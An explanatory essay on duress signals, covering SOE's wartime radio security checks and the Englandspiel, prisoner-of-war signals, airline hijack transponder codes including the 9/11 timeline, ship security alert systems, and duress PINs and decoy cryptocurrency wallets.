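In 1942 and 1943, many messages from captured Dutch radio operators reached London without the agreed sign that the sender was free, yet the British kept parachuting agents into German hands. Historians know far more about this failure than outsiders know about duress signals at nuclear sites. A Dutch parliamentary commission asked more than 200 witnesses some 68,000 questions about the wartime secret services, and people on both sides wrote memoirs. The largest gap in the record is the messages themselves, which British officials burned after the war.

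### The bluff check and the true check

Britain set up the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. Its agents sent coded reports to London by radio. SOE gave each operator security checks, which were deliberate errors to include in every message. Operators were to leave these errors out if the Germans captured them and made them transmit.

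SOE gave each operator two security checks because interrogators who knew about the system would demand to know his check. Becker and Becker (2024), in *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen*, a history of the affair, quote a 1949 Foreign Office letter that explains the difference. The operator could reveal his bluff check under interrogation, and it would keep appearing in his messages. He was never to reveal his true check, and London would know from its absence that the Germans had him.

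Suppose an operator's true check is to get every sixteenth letter wrong, and his bluff check is to misspell "stop", the word that ends each sentence of a telegram. While he is free, he sends:

ARRIVED SAFELY STIP SEND NEW RADIO STEP

The I of "stip" is the sixteenth letter and the E of "step" is the thirty-second, so the message contains both checks. After his capture he sends:

ALL WELL STIP SEND MORE MONEY STEP

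The captured agent has misspelt "stop" twice, as he told the Germans he always does. But his true check, an error in the sixteenth letter, is missing, because that letter is now the M of "more" and is correct.

In the first message the same two errors serve as both checks, which protects the operator's lie. *Re: Leo Marks* (Reinhold, 2001) quotes the cryptographer Steven Bellovin, who pointed out that the Gestapo had a stack of old messages to test a prisoner's claims against. An interrogator who decodes this operator's earlier message finds "stip" and "step", as the operator claimed. If the operator had invented a check that appeared in none of his old messages, the interrogator would know he was lying.

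### Huub Lauwers

SOE parachuted Huub Lauwers, a radio operator, and Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, into the Netherlands in November 1941. A Dutch informer working for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, won the trust of Taconis's contacts, while German listening posts traced the transmitter to The Hague. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested Lauwers, who was carrying three unsent coded messages.

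Hermann Giskes, who ran the Abwehr's counter-espionage in the Netherlands, asked Lauwers to keep transmitting. Lauwers later told the parliamentary commission that SOE's instructions allowed him to agree, to avoid torture or worse, as long as he left out his check. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, he also made Giskes promise to keep Taconis away from any court that would have him shot. Lauwers's true check was an error in the sixteenth letter or at a multiple of sixteen, but he told the Germans it was writing "step" or "stip" for "stop".

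Lauwers first sent the three messages he had coded before his arrest, which still contained the true check. TracesOfWar dates his first message without it to 19 March, while Time's *Books*, a review of Giskes's memoir, dates the omission to four days earlier. Either way, the change should have stood out, because Lauwers had included the check correctly in all 17 messages he sent while free.

MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, still received all of SOE's radio traffic. It noticed that the check was missing and told SOE. Major Charles Blizard, who ran SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed an agent's arrival but went ahead with a supply drop. Lauwers took the delay as a sign that London had understood him and was now deceiving the Germans in return.

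The Germans were also unsure whether they were deceiving the British or being deceived themselves. When a British bomber came in low over their signal lights in the early hours of 28 March, they wondered whether it would drop bombs. Instead it dropped four containers and an agent, Nol Baatsen, whom they arrested. Lauwers refused to transmit again until Giskes promised that the Germans would not execute the agents they caught. Giskes had obtained a written guarantee from Himmler's headquarters that the agents would live, according to The Spectator's *Counter-Espionage* (1953), but the SS did not honour it.

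Lauwers said he also tried to send the word "caught", first by putting "cau" and "ght" in place of routine three-letter signals, and later by sending the whole word and pretending it was a slip of the key. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong thought this could easily have gone unnoticed. Young operators wrote down the letters without understanding them, other people decoded the text, and the Dutch section received a copy without the meaningless letters at the beginning and end. Because the telegrams no longer exist, nobody can confirm that Lauwers sent these extra warnings. The missing checks are better established, since a later head of the Dutch section acknowledged them in August 1945.

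### London's replies

Han Jordaan, an SOE operator whom the Germans captured in early May 1942, also withheld his security check at first. A German sent the first message on his radio without it. London replied that Jordaan should teach a new operator how to use security checks, and should not forget his own. Jordaan could hardly keep pretending that he had no check, so he gave it to Giskes. The Germans could then put the correct check in every message they sent in his name, making the messages look genuine.

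Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, describe a similar reply in the files that Britain released that year, "You ought to use your security checks." SOE's French section made the same mistake with Gilbert Norman, an operator captured by the Germans in Paris in June 1943. The History Herald's *Between Silk and Cyanide*, a review of a memoir by SOE's head of codes, says that London accused Norman of a serious breach of security for forgetting his check. SOE strictly forbade mentioning checks in messages. In this account, the rebuke so disillusioned Norman that he began to cooperate with his captors.

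### Agents dropped to German reception parties

The Germans called the operation Englandspiel, the England game. From May 1942, London announced new agents over the captured radios, and the agents were to land beside lights set out by a resistance "reception committee". Two Dutch policemen who worked for the Germans, Leo Poos and Marten Slagter, often posed as the committee. They chatted with the agents, who took them for patriots and told them a good deal, before handcuffing them.

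Interrogators told each prisoner that a traitor in London had betrayed him, and supported the claim with details they had learned from earlier prisoners, such as the colour of a classroom wall at his training school. Many new prisoners saw no point in withholding what the Germans already seemed to know, and some gave up their security checks. Gerard van Hemert, who landed in July 1942, withheld his. London's staff noted on his telegrams that the check was missing, but kept in touch with him anyway.

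Each captured operator gave the Germans another link to London. By the end of October 1942 they were running twelve. They used these links to report sabotage that had never happened, and supported the reports with stories in the Dutch press and small staged attacks. After a sham assault on a radio station in August 1942, Blizard announced a British decoration for Taconis, who was in a German prison. When London asked for a resistance leader to return and report, the Germans replied that he was indispensable, and later that he had died in a gunfight.

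An SOE memo of May 1943 reported 62 sabotage cells and about 420 men, well equipped and ready for action. That month SOE dropped the operation's last three agents to a German reception party.

### Two prisoners escape

Pieter Dourlein, an agent imprisoned at Haaren, smuggled out a warning through the Dutch resistance that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. It reached London in June 1943. SOE investigated but, according to Becker and Becker, mainly doubted the source.

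At the end of August, Dourlein and another agent, Ben Ubbink, squeezed through the windows above their cell doors. They hid in a bathroom until after midnight and then, during a thunderstorm, climbed down a rope made of bed straps. In November they reached Switzerland, where the Dutch military attaché telegraphed London that the whole organisation was in German hands.

Giskes had prepared for this by posing as a loyal agent and radioing London that the Gestapo had caught the two men, turned them and sent them to Britain as spies. When they arrived in February 1944, British interrogators suspected them, and the authorities later held them in Brixton Prison. They were not free until June. Unlike a missing security check, their warning was clear and detailed, but the British still had to decide whether to trust them.

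By then the captured radios were bringing the Germans little of value, and Giskes ended the operation with an uncoded message mocking London for trying to do business in the Netherlands "without our assistance". The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on papers that an Abwehr major gave to the British in 1945, cites Giskes's report from the month he sent it. According to that report, one link carried the message on 1 April, another on 3 April, and a third carried part of it on 4 April before London refused further contact. The popular story that he sent it on all the links on April Fool's Day comes from his memoir.

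### The number captured and killed

Sources differ on how many Dutch agents the Germans captured after SOE dropped them. Becker and Becker count 51. The released files list 56 agents sent up to October 1943, of whom 43 landed among Germans and eight survived. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002) gives more than 50 captured. It reviews M. R. D. Foot's history, which Foot wrote with full access to the surviving official papers. Giskes's memoir gives 54 captured and 47 executed.

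The counts may differ partly because MI6 also lost agents in the Netherlands. In August 1943 the Germans held 48 SOE agents and eight MI6 agents at Haaren. By any of these counts, the Germans captured about 50 SOE agents and killed more than 40. Most died in September 1944 at Mauthausen concentration camp in Austria, where guards forced them to carry heavy stones out of a quarry and shot those still alive the next day.

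The operation also killed people who had never worked for SOE. De Jong put the total at about 130 dead, and the Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on the flights.

### Habit and garbled messages

In 1949 the Foreign Office gave three reasons why SOE had misread the missing checks. Interference had garbled many messages from the Netherlands, so staff often could not tell whether a check was there. Agents found the system hard to understand, and many forgot it. SOE had also learned from its work elsewhere not to treat a missing check as decisive.

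These are real weaknesses, because an ordinary lapse can look the same as the distress signal. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five messages from free operators lacks a readable check and that captured operators always leave it out. Suppose also that officers in London initially put the chance that the Germans have captured Lauwers at 10 percent. One missing check raises that chance to only 36 percent, and a reasonable officer might wait for the next message. A second missing check raises it to 74 percent, and a third to 93 percent.

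The calculation assumes that each lapse is independent, which would be wrong for an operator who had never understood the rule. But Lauwers had followed it 17 times in a row. An operator whose check was missing one time in five would complete a run of 17 only about once in 44 tries.

SOE's staff looked into each missing security check separately and did not compare messages over a longer period, according to TracesOfWar. The Foreign Office conceded in a private letter to Admiral John Godfrey, a former head of naval intelligence, that several technical clues had meant little on their own but together should have shown that something was wrong.

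MI6, which had agents in the same country, handled missing checks much better. In February 1942 the Germans persuaded a captured MI6 operator, Willem van der Reyden, to call London. He left out his check, and MI6 broke contact. According to the CIA note, a German police officer wrote in his memoir that London did not answer, and wartime German papers support his account. When the Germans tried again that October with the radio of another MI6 agent, Peter Niermeyer, MI6 noticed the missing check in the first message and stopped replying.

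MI6 must sometimes have risked abandoning an agent who was still free but had made a mistake. That would have been a serious loss, but SOE risked sending the next agent to a German reception party. Reinhold concludes from the affair that anyone who uses such checks needs a clear procedure for handling a failed one. If staff routinely accept messages that fail, they learn to ignore the check.

Another possible safeguard was the operator's touch on the Morse key, which colleagues called his "fist". The Spectator's reviewer argued in 1953 that a trained listener knows a familiar fist as surely as a radio announcer's voice. Six German policemen had together operated more than fourteen links, so the reviewer suspected either treachery or almost inconceivable incompetence. The Foreign Office, however, maintained that many captured agents did their own transmitting, that only a very expert listener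 would notice a substitute, and that the machine for measuring an operator's fist was not yet in use. The first point applies to Lauwers in the spring of 1942 but not to the links that Germans operated from the start.

### Officers who wanted the network to be real

The Foreign Office letter added a fourth, psychological reason. People who run secret operations resist the idea that the enemy has their agent, and some keep believing in him against all the evidence. Van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, suggests that psychologists would call this tunnel vision. Judd notes that the same weakness helped stop the Germans from realising that Britain controlled their spies.

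SOE's officers also had an institutional reason to believe in their Dutch network. MI6, the Foreign Office and the Air Ministry resented the new service, and its existence was twice in doubt. Admitting that the Germans controlled the network would have helped SOE's rivals, and when the truth emerged in late 1943, the military chiefs reconsidered SOE's future.

SOE's own post-mortem supports this explanation better than the one about garbled messages. It found that the head of the section had ignored serious doubts raised as early as July 1942. It also criticised the staff for failing to test their suspicions. A test might have been as simple as a question about the agent's private life that no interrogator would have thought to ask.

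The two explanations are compatible. Blizard could attribute each missing check to a careless agent or bad reception, and his hopes for the network made him readier to do so. The Germans also deceived SOE through captured radios in Belgium for six months and in France for ten, so the failure can't be blamed on one officer.

### The theory of deliberate sacrifice

Some Dutch writers could not believe that incompetence explained so much. Hans van der Starp, a lawyer, wrote in 1949 that Britain had sacrificed the agents for a military or political purpose. Jo Wolters made the case more carefully in a 2003 doctoral thesis, arguing that MI6 and the committee that ran Britain's double agents had used the agents of SOE's Dutch section, without the section's knowledge, to mislead Germany about Allied plans and so tie down German troops in the west.

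Becker and Becker reject the claim that Britain knowingly dropped agents into captivity, because no established fact supports it. Their account of private Foreign Office correspondence from 1949 also counts against it. Officials were alarmed enough to ask whether this had happened. Ivo Mallet, a senior official, listed four explanations and found stupidity, laziness or carelessness the least unlikely.

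That correspondence does not settle the matter, because the officials relied for their answers on MI6, the main suspect in Wolters's theory. MI6's wartime behaviour is better evidence against the theory. MI6 told SOE about Lauwers's missing check in 1942, and in 1943 it passed on, through the Dutch, the report that eight parachutists were in German hands. Either warning could have ended the deception that MI6 was supposedly running.

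The theory also doesn't fit the dates. The Allies did not choose a landing site until 1943, so the early drops can't have been part of a plan to hide it. Pieter Hans Hoets, another lawyer who had argued for a British deception, withdrew the claim in 2006 after talking to Foot.

Others blamed a traitor, usually Seymour Bingham, who took over the Dutch section from Blizard. Bingham was not working in the section when the operation began. The rumour came from Joseph Schreieder, the German police officer who interrogated the agents. He told them that a man named Bingham had betrayed them, and admitted after the war that this was a trick to break them.

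### Leo Marks and the missing mistakes

Leo Marks took charge of the codes used by SOE's agents in 1942. His 1998 memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*, describes a clue that did not depend on security checks. Frightened people coding by hand make mistakes, and agents everywhere else in occupied Europe made many. The messages from the Netherlands had none, and Marks concluded that someone was coding them in safety and comfort.

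German military operators customarily ended a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler". Marks also described setting a trap by having a British operator add "HH" to a routine message. The supposed Dutch agent instantly sent "HH" back. Marks said it still took months to convince the officers in charge.

Historians treat the memoir with some caution. The Times obituary, *Leo Marks* (2001), calls it "startlingly at variance" with the accounts of other SOE insiders, and dates his public telling of the "HH" story to 1989, more than 45 years after the event. The historian Donald Cameron Watt (1998), in *Thursday Book*, admired the memoir but observed that Marks was far from seeing the overall picture. Marks spoke no Dutch and had never worked in the field.

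Marks's account also conflicts with the Foreign Office's. Marks was suspicious because the Dutch messages were so free of coding errors, while the Foreign Office said that many were too garbled to show whether a check was missing. Both could be partly right, since interference can garble a perfectly coded message. But according to the obituary, Marks said that the messages also arrived undamaged. No one kept the telegrams, which could have settled this.

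The post-mortem confirms that the head of the Dutch section ignored early doubts, and the missing checks are documented, so the case against the section does not depend on Marks's trap. Marks's account is most useful for the idea that a receiver can look for signs of coercion that the sender never agreed to give.

The checks themselves could still work. After April 1944, SOE started again with new agents and dropped them without reception committees. Watt writes that the Germans caught two of them, but that this time London understood their deliberate mistakes.

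### Jeremiah Denton

Prisoners on film usually have no private signal arranged with anyone who will see them. Jeremiah Denton, a US Navy pilot shot down over North Vietnam in July 1965, instead used Morse code, which many strangers knew. In May 1966 his captors put him in front of a television camera for an interview with a Japanese reporter. While he answered aloud, he blinked the word "torture", pretending that the lights hurt his eyes.

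The word takes fifteen long and short blinks. They are harder to explain away than a missing error, because a tired man might forget a security check but would be very unlikely to blink seven letters in the right order by accident. The message could still be missed without a close look, but US naval intelligence caught it when the film reached America. It gave the government its first clear confirmation that North Vietnam was torturing American prisoners.

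The blinking did not free Denton, who remained a prisoner until February 1973. His captors tortured him again after the interview, but he attributed this to his saying aloud that he supported his government's position, whatever it was. The captors had missed the blinking, and the American officials who understood it had good reason not to reveal it.

### The crew of the USS *Pueblo*

North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, a US Navy intelligence ship, in January 1968 and held its 82 surviving crew members for eleven months. It made them sign confessions and pose for photographs meant to show how well it treated them. In several pictures, crew members extended their middle fingers, which they told the guards was a Hawaiian good luck sign.

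The gesture showed Americans that the men despised the performance and were not taking part willingly. The ship's commander, Lloyd Bucher, showed similar contempt in a forced confession. He said that the crew wished to "paean" North Korea, pronouncing the word for a song of praise like "pee on".

In October 1968 Time magazine printed one of the photographs and explained what the fingers meant. The North Koreans learned of this, and in December the guards beat the crew for about a week, which the men later called Hell Week. The gesture seems not to have helped bring about the crew's release just before Christmas, which came after an American general signed an admission of spying that he had declared false before signing.

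SOE broke its own rule when it reminded Jordaan of his security check over a radio that the Germans might control. Time magazine had less to hide, and its editors were reporting a good story about defiant prisoners. But the guards learned more from the magazine's explanation of the raised middle finger than American readers did, because most of those readers already understood the gesture.

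## Hijack codes in aircraft and security alerts on ships

The duress code for airline pilots is 7500. It has the same meaning worldwide, and aviation authorities publish it, so any hijacker can look it up. Merchant ships instead have a hidden button, required by an international convention. There is no well-known count of how often crews have used either one, whereas the FBI has recorded bank staff setting off alarms in thousands of crimes in a single year. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, which are far better documented in aviation than in shipping.

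### Four digits on a radar screen

An airliner's transponder is a radio that answers signals from ground radar with a four-digit code. Air traffic controllers assign each flight its own code so their screens can show which aircraft is which. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. *Schiphol hijack false alarm*, a blog post by the security company Pen Test Partners, lists three codes that pilots use in trouble: 7700 for a general emergency, 7600 for lost communications and 7500 for a hijacking.

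The pilot sets 7500 on the same panel as any other code, and nothing changes in the cabin. But the panel shows the digits, so a hijacker in the cockpit who knows the code can recognize it.

The code sets off a special emergency indicator at every radar facility, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. The controller's screen shows "HIJK" or "HJ" beside the aircraft, according to a controllers' order reposted on PointSixtyFive.

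A pilot who can speak but cannot reach the transponder panel can use a duress phrase, which in the United States is "transponder seven five zero zero". Mongolia's official guidance, AIS Mongolia's *ENR 1.13 Unlawful interference* (2023), instructs pilots to say "channel seven five zero zero" after their call sign. Controllers should recognise the number in either phrase, while a hijacker who doesn't know it may mistake it for ordinary radio talk.

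Controllers have to rule out a mistake without giving the pilot away. The FAA's *ENR 1.13 Unlawful Interference* sets out how:

1. The controller asks the pilot to verify the code. The question uses the number and leaves out the word "hijack".
2. If nothing is wrong, the pilot says so openly. The controller then has her check the digits on the panel and change them.
3. If she says yes or does not answer, the controller asks nothing more. He follows the flight, responds to her requests and notifies the authorities.

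From then on, the order on PointSixtyFive forbids the controller to mention the hijacking unless the pilot does so first or a federal security coordinator tells the controller to.

Counting silence as a yes is a good choice because it lets the pilot confirm the signal by doing nothing, but a crew who miss the question will also appear to have confirmed a hijacking. A hijacker who understands the question can order the pilot to deny the hijacking, and the FAA's procedure has no special wording for a forced denial.

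If a pilot reports a hijacking aloud, the controller tells her to set her transponder to 7500. Controllers never assign this code without a report of a hijacking, and a pilot who receives it by mistake should refuse it.

If a hijacked American airliner has left its route, the FAA also asks the pilot to fly towards the destination the hijacker has announced, at no more than 400 knots and preferably between 10,000 and 25,000 feet. This assumes that the pilot is still flying the aircraft and that the hijacker wants to land somewhere.

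### 11 September 2001

None of the four hijacked crews is known to have sent 7500 on 11 September 2001. The minute-by-minute account by the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, includes transponders shutting off and one changing its code, but no hijack code from any of the aircraft.

The official FAA procedure relied heavily on a signal from the crew, as it assumed that a pilot would report a hijacking by radio or by sending 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up to FAA headquarters, then to the Pentagon's command centre and the office of the Secretary of Defense. If that office approved, fighters would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. Controllers would also try to get the aircraft to send 7500 so that the military could track it.

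| Flight | Likely takeover | Transponder | What controllers noticed | Military learned | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | Off at 8:21 | Hijacker's voice on the radio, about 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | Code changed at 8:47 | Wrong code and no reply, from 8:51 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | Off at 8:56 | Disappearance from radar, 8:56 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37 |
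| United 93 | 9:28 | Off at 9:41 | Screams at 9:28, bomb threat at 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The controller handling American 11 spent ten minutes treating it as an aircraft with a fault. He learned it had been hijacked when a hijacker trying to calm the passengers broadcast to air traffic control by mistake, probably because he did not know how to work the radio.

The airline had heard earlier, at 8:19, when Betty Ong, a flight attendant, phoned American's reservations office and said she thought they were being hijacked. Her call lasted about 25 minutes. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* notes that she was acting outside her training. Flight attendants were trained to communicate with the cockpit crew in a hijacking, which was impossible once the cockpit had stopped answering. Her warning took ten minutes to get from the reservations office through the airline's operations centre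 to air traffic control, which by then already knew.

United 175's transponder changed its code twice within a minute. According to Oredigger61, a website that analyses the air traffic records, it ended on 3321, which had no special meaning to controllers. They usually attributed a wrong code to pilot error or inattention. The website's author thinks the hijacker chose 3321 deliberately. The controller was busy searching for American 11 and did not notice the new code for about four minutes. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, he asked the crew to return to the proper code and got no answer.

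American 77 vanished from the screen of a controller who had not heard about the other hijackings, and he concluded that it had suffered a serious failure and was gone. His centre asked the Air Force to look for a crashed airliner while the aircraft flew east towards Washington, untracked for 36 minutes.

The pilots of United 93 had the best chance to send the hijack code. A United dispatcher's warning about cockpit intrusions reached them at 9:24, and two minutes later the captain asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28, and the transponder kept working for another 13 minutes. One of the pilots shouted "Mayday" and then "get out of here" over the radio. The controller could not make out the first call, and spent the next few minutes asking other aircraft whether they had heard screaming. If a pilot had set the code, the controller would have known at once which aircraft was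 in trouble and why, but setting four digits is harder than shouting when a pilot is fighting for his life.

Nobody sent the hijack code, most likely because the attacks happened so fast. A flight attendant on United 175 reported that the hijackers had killed both pilots. Crews had also learned to expect a different kind of hijacking. The industry's hijacking doctrine, the "Common Strategy", was above all to cooperate and avoid confrontation, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004). A pilot who cooperates with a hijacker normally stays in her seat, where she can reach the transponder, but these hijackers had brought their own pilots and did not need the crew.

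The code probably would not have saved American 11's target. Two fighters took off from Cape Cod at 8:53, about 28 minutes after the controller realised what was happening. If the pilots had sent 7500 at 8:14 and everything else had taken just as long, the fighters would have taken off at about 8:42. They would have had less than five minutes to cover the 153 miles to New York, which an F-15 could not do. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that controllers in Boston would have skipped the official chain and contacted the military themselves, as they did that day.

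United 93 is even stronger evidence that the crew's silence was not the only problem. FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking by 9:34, 29 minutes before the crash. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. They were told that people higher up had to make that decision, and nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with the flight. The military first heard of the hijacking four minutes after the crash.

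### Two hijackings since then

On 17 February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 767 flying from Addis Ababa to Rome began transmitting 7500 over Sudan. Fear of Landing's *Hijack by the Pilot* (2014) reports that the captain was locked out of the cockpit at about the same time. The co-pilot, alone at the controls, flew to Geneva to ask for asylum. He told the airport that he needed to land for fuel and then announced the hijacking.

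AirlineRatings' *Pilot hijack* says the code raised the alert, so the system worked for the receiver. Two Italian fighters escorted the aircraft, and the passengers did not know anything was wrong, according to DW's *Co-pilot behind hijacking*. After landing, the co-pilot climbed down a rope from the cockpit window and gave himself up.

But the code was probably not a duress signal. If the captain was already outside the cockpit, only the hijacker could have set it. DW reports that the hijacker, who was the co-pilot, alerted the authorities himself. He had reason to, since he wanted controllers to clear a path for him and the Swiss police to meet him. A count of hijackings in which an aircraft sent 7500 would include this one, even though it isn't evidence of whether a threatened pilot can use the code.

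A pilot in Belize did signal under attack, but used 7700, the general emergency code, rather than the hijack code. On 17 April 2025 a man with a knife tried to take over a small Tropic Air aircraft carrying 15 passengers and demanded to leave the country. *Knife-wielding man reportedly attempts hijacking of Tropicair flight*, from the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, shows the aircraft sending 7700 six minutes after take-off, at only about 1,000 feet.

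The aircraft had only one pilot, and the Government of Belize Press Office (2025) says that the hijacker assaulted him. The reason he chose 7700 is not public. People on the ground could still tell from the less specific code that he needed help, and a police helicopter followed the aircraft while it circled but could do little else. Walsh reports in *Tropic Air Flight Hijacked In Belize* that a passenger with a stab wound and a punctured lung shot the hijacker dead. The aircraft landed safely after about an hour and 40 minutes in the air.

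### A lesson at the gate

On the evening of 6 November 2019, an Air Europa pilot set off a hijack alert from a parked aircraft at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. He was instructing a trainee while the first passengers boarded for Madrid, according to DutchNews' *Pilot in Schiphol security scare was instructing a trainee at the time* (2019). Pen Test Partners strongly suspected that he had been demonstrating how to enter the codes with the transponder transmitting when it should have been on standby.

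The authorities locked down pier D. The Daily Herald cites Dutch reports that heavily armed arrest teams went to the airport. Two trauma helicopters took off, according to Aviation24.be's *Suspicious situation on board Air Europa Airbus A330 at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport*. Officials declared an emergency level meant for events with major consequences for the local population. DutchNews' *Schiphol security alert is a false alarm, military police alerted by mistake* (2019) reports that the prime minister was following developments.

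Passengers and crew were off the aircraft by about half past eight, and the airline apologised on Twitter soon afterwards. The local mayor said it took two hours to give the all-clear. A passenger from Dublin told the BBC that his flight had waited on the tarmac for about an hour. Flights continued at other piers, according to Airwise's *Air Europa Pilot Error Caused Schiphol Security Alert* (2019).

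The controller's question is meant to catch this kind of mistake. It is unclear whether anyone asked the Air Europa crew, or whether they were listening. A pilot who is teaching at the gate may well miss a radio call, and under the American rules controllers would treat the silence as a yes.

Air Europa did not discipline the pilot and said he was not to blame. This policy is sensible because a pilot who expects punishment for a false alarm may hesitate to send the signal during a real hijacking. Schiphol had also had a hijack scare seven years earlier, without this kind of pilot error, when security forces surrounded a Vueling flight from Malaga with about 180 passengers. DW's *Dutch security forces surround plane in false hijack scare* (2012) attributes that incident to a misunderstanding between the pilot and the control tower.

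In September 2026, a Flydubai flight from Dubai to Israel sent both 7700 and 7500, and fighters took off to meet it. *Flydubai Flight Scare* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the alert was later linked to a fight between the two pilots, and that the aircraft landed safely in Saudi Arabia. This was not a hijacking in the usual sense, but the FAA's definition of a special emergency covers any hostile act on board that threatens the aircraft's safety, and a fight in the cockpit could easily do that. Whether this was a false alarm depends on which pilot set the code and why.

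### A hidden button at sea

The attacks of 2001 also led governments to require a duress signal on ships. In December 2002 they added a security chapter, XI-2, to SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Regulation 6 of that chapter requires a Ship Security Alert System on passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage and mobile drilling rigs, when they make international voyages. The requirement took effect in stages from July 2004.

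The crew must be able to send the alert from the bridge and at least one other place. If pirates take the bridge, an officer may still be able to reach another button. The crew's security plan normally records where the buttons are, but the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) can let the ship keep that information in a separate document for the master and senior officers. This makes the buttons harder for pirates to find, but a junior sailor who escapes capture may not know where they are either.

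Suppose that pirates board a tanker in the Indian Ocean. The alert should then travel as follows:

1. An officer presses the button. No alarm sounds on board, and the system sends nothing to other ships, whose crews might otherwise call the tanker by radio and give the officer away.
2. The equipment sends a message ashore, usually by satellite, with the ship's identity, its position, the time and an indication that its security is under threat. The alert continues until someone switches it off or resets it.
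3. The message reaches whichever authority the flag state has chosen. This can include the shipping company.
4. The flag state must immediately notify the countries near the ship's position.
5. Those countries, or a naval force patrolling the area, decide whether to send a warship or an aircraft.

SOLAS requires governments to pass the alert on but does not require any navy to respond. Many ships are registered in distant countries with no warships to send, so the first government to learn of an attack may only be able to make phone calls.

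The people ashore also have to decide whether the alert is real. They have no standard question like the air traffic controller's, and a call asking whether there are pirates on board could endanger the crew. The company could phone about something routine, such as the arrival time, and listen for anything odd in the answer. A duress word would help if the company and the captain had agreed on one.

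The international performance standard requires the alert button to be protected against accidental presses, but the user must not have to break a seal or lid to reach it, since that would take time and leave visible evidence. Even if each ship rarely sends an alert by mistake, false alerts from a large fleet could outnumber real ones, as they can with office alarms.

Tests can cause false alerts too. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency responsible for SOLAS, asks ships in its guidance to warn the flag state and others concerned before a test, so that nobody launches a rescue. A ship that sends a real alert by mistake should correct the error quickly. A full test is worth the trouble because it checks both that the button works and that the message reaches the right people, rather than a former employee's inbox.

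It is hard to tell how often the system has helped against pirates. Crews who see armed men approaching in a small boat can call for help openly, using the radio and telephone as well as the button. If a warship then arrives, the button may have contributed nothing. The button matters most once attackers are on board and watching the crew, or when the threat comes from someone already on the ship.

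### Reaching the control, and waiting for help

A ship's security alert button is much easier to use under attack than an aircraft's transponder. An officer only has to press it once and needs no code, and nothing on board shows that he has done so. A pilot has to set four digits on a panel that the hijacker may be able to see. A hijacker in the cockpit can also change the code or switch the transponder off, and hijackers switched it off on three of the four flights seized on 11 September 2001.

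A pilot who sends a hijack code has the advantage that a controller is usually already watching the aircraft and talking to its crew. A ship's security alert may instead wake a company employee who has never received a real one.

Ships have more time than aircraft, but help is often further away. A warship 100 nautical miles away needs four hours to arrive at 25 knots. A helicopter would take 50 minutes at 120 knots, and pirates can climb aboard in much less than that. Four hours may be soon enough if the crew have locked themselves in a strongroom with water and a working radio, but if the pirates already hold them at gunpoint, the warship's arrival begins a hostage negotiation.

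Fighters can reach an airliner sooner, and they can follow it, report where it goes or shoot it down. But they cannot put anyone on board, so the people best placed to stop a hijacker in flight are those already on the aircraft, like the passenger in Belize.

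## Duress PINs on phones and cryptocurrency wallets

A duress PIN on a phone or a cryptocurrency wallet is meant to keep data or money from the coercer, and it usually doesn't alert anyone. It can therefore work where no police are near, or where the coercer is a police officer. But when no help is coming, the victim's safety depends on what the coercer does when he fails to get what he wants.

Many owners of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies keep the secret keys to their money themselves, often on a small device called a hardware wallet. Fortune (2025) pointed out that a robber can steal this money without carrying anything away, by forcing the owner to enter a passcode and send it to a wallet overseas. There is no bank to cap the sum or reverse the transfer. People in the industry call this a wrench attack, after a web comic in which attackers use a $5 wrench to get past expensive encryption.

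### Erasing the phone

GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, lets a phone's owner set a duress PIN alongside the normal one. Entering the duress PIN destroys the keys needed to decrypt the phone's storage and erases the eSIM, the phone's built-in digital SIM card. According to Android Authority's *I use a duress PIN to protect my data* (2025), the duress PIN works wherever the phone asks for a PIN, including inside an app, and takes effect without confirmation. Users of the GrapheneOS forum explain that the owner has to set both a duress PIN and a duress password, to cover whichever the phone requests.

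An iteration attack fails here because no other PIN can bring the data back after the first duress entry. But anyone who has heard of the feature could guess from the phone's behavior that it had been wiped. US customs officers who entered such a PIN in Atlanta in January 2025 said the screen went blank and flashed several times, and the phone seemed to restart.

Erasure suits data that the owner would rather lose than reveal, such as a journalist's list of sources. It is much less useful for protecting cryptocurrency, because the phone holds only the keys to the money. A careful owner keeps a paper backup of the keys, which a robber can demand next, and an owner without a backup loses her savings when the keys are erased.

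A duress PIN can also erase a phone by accident. Some GrapheneOS users suggest choosing an obvious one, such as 1234, so that a thief erases the phone on the first guess, but a curious child could do the same. Schneier's *Duress Codes for Fingerprint Access Control* (2017) publicised a similar idea from Mike Specter, in which one finger would switch off fingerprint unlocking and another would wipe the phone. Readers soon objected that an owner could wipe the phone while pulling it out of a pocket, and asked whether using the feature would be obstruction of justice.

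### Showing a decoy

A decoy gives the coercer something to take. Most wallets generate their keys from a seed phrase, a list of ordinary words. Adding a secret passphrase to the same words produces a different wallet, and nothing in the original wallet shows that the second exists. Encryption programs such as VeraCrypt can hide files in a similar way. One password opens a volume of harmless documents, and another opens a second volume hidden in what looks like the first volume's empty space.

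Abbie (2025), in *Four Dollars Took Away Four Years of Wealth*, describes a hardware wallet made by OneKey, Abbie's employer. One PIN opens the everyday wallet, which serves as a decoy, and another opens a hidden wallet. Abbie also suggests monitoring the decoy so that relatives receive an alert when money leaves it, which would turn the decoy into a true duress signal.

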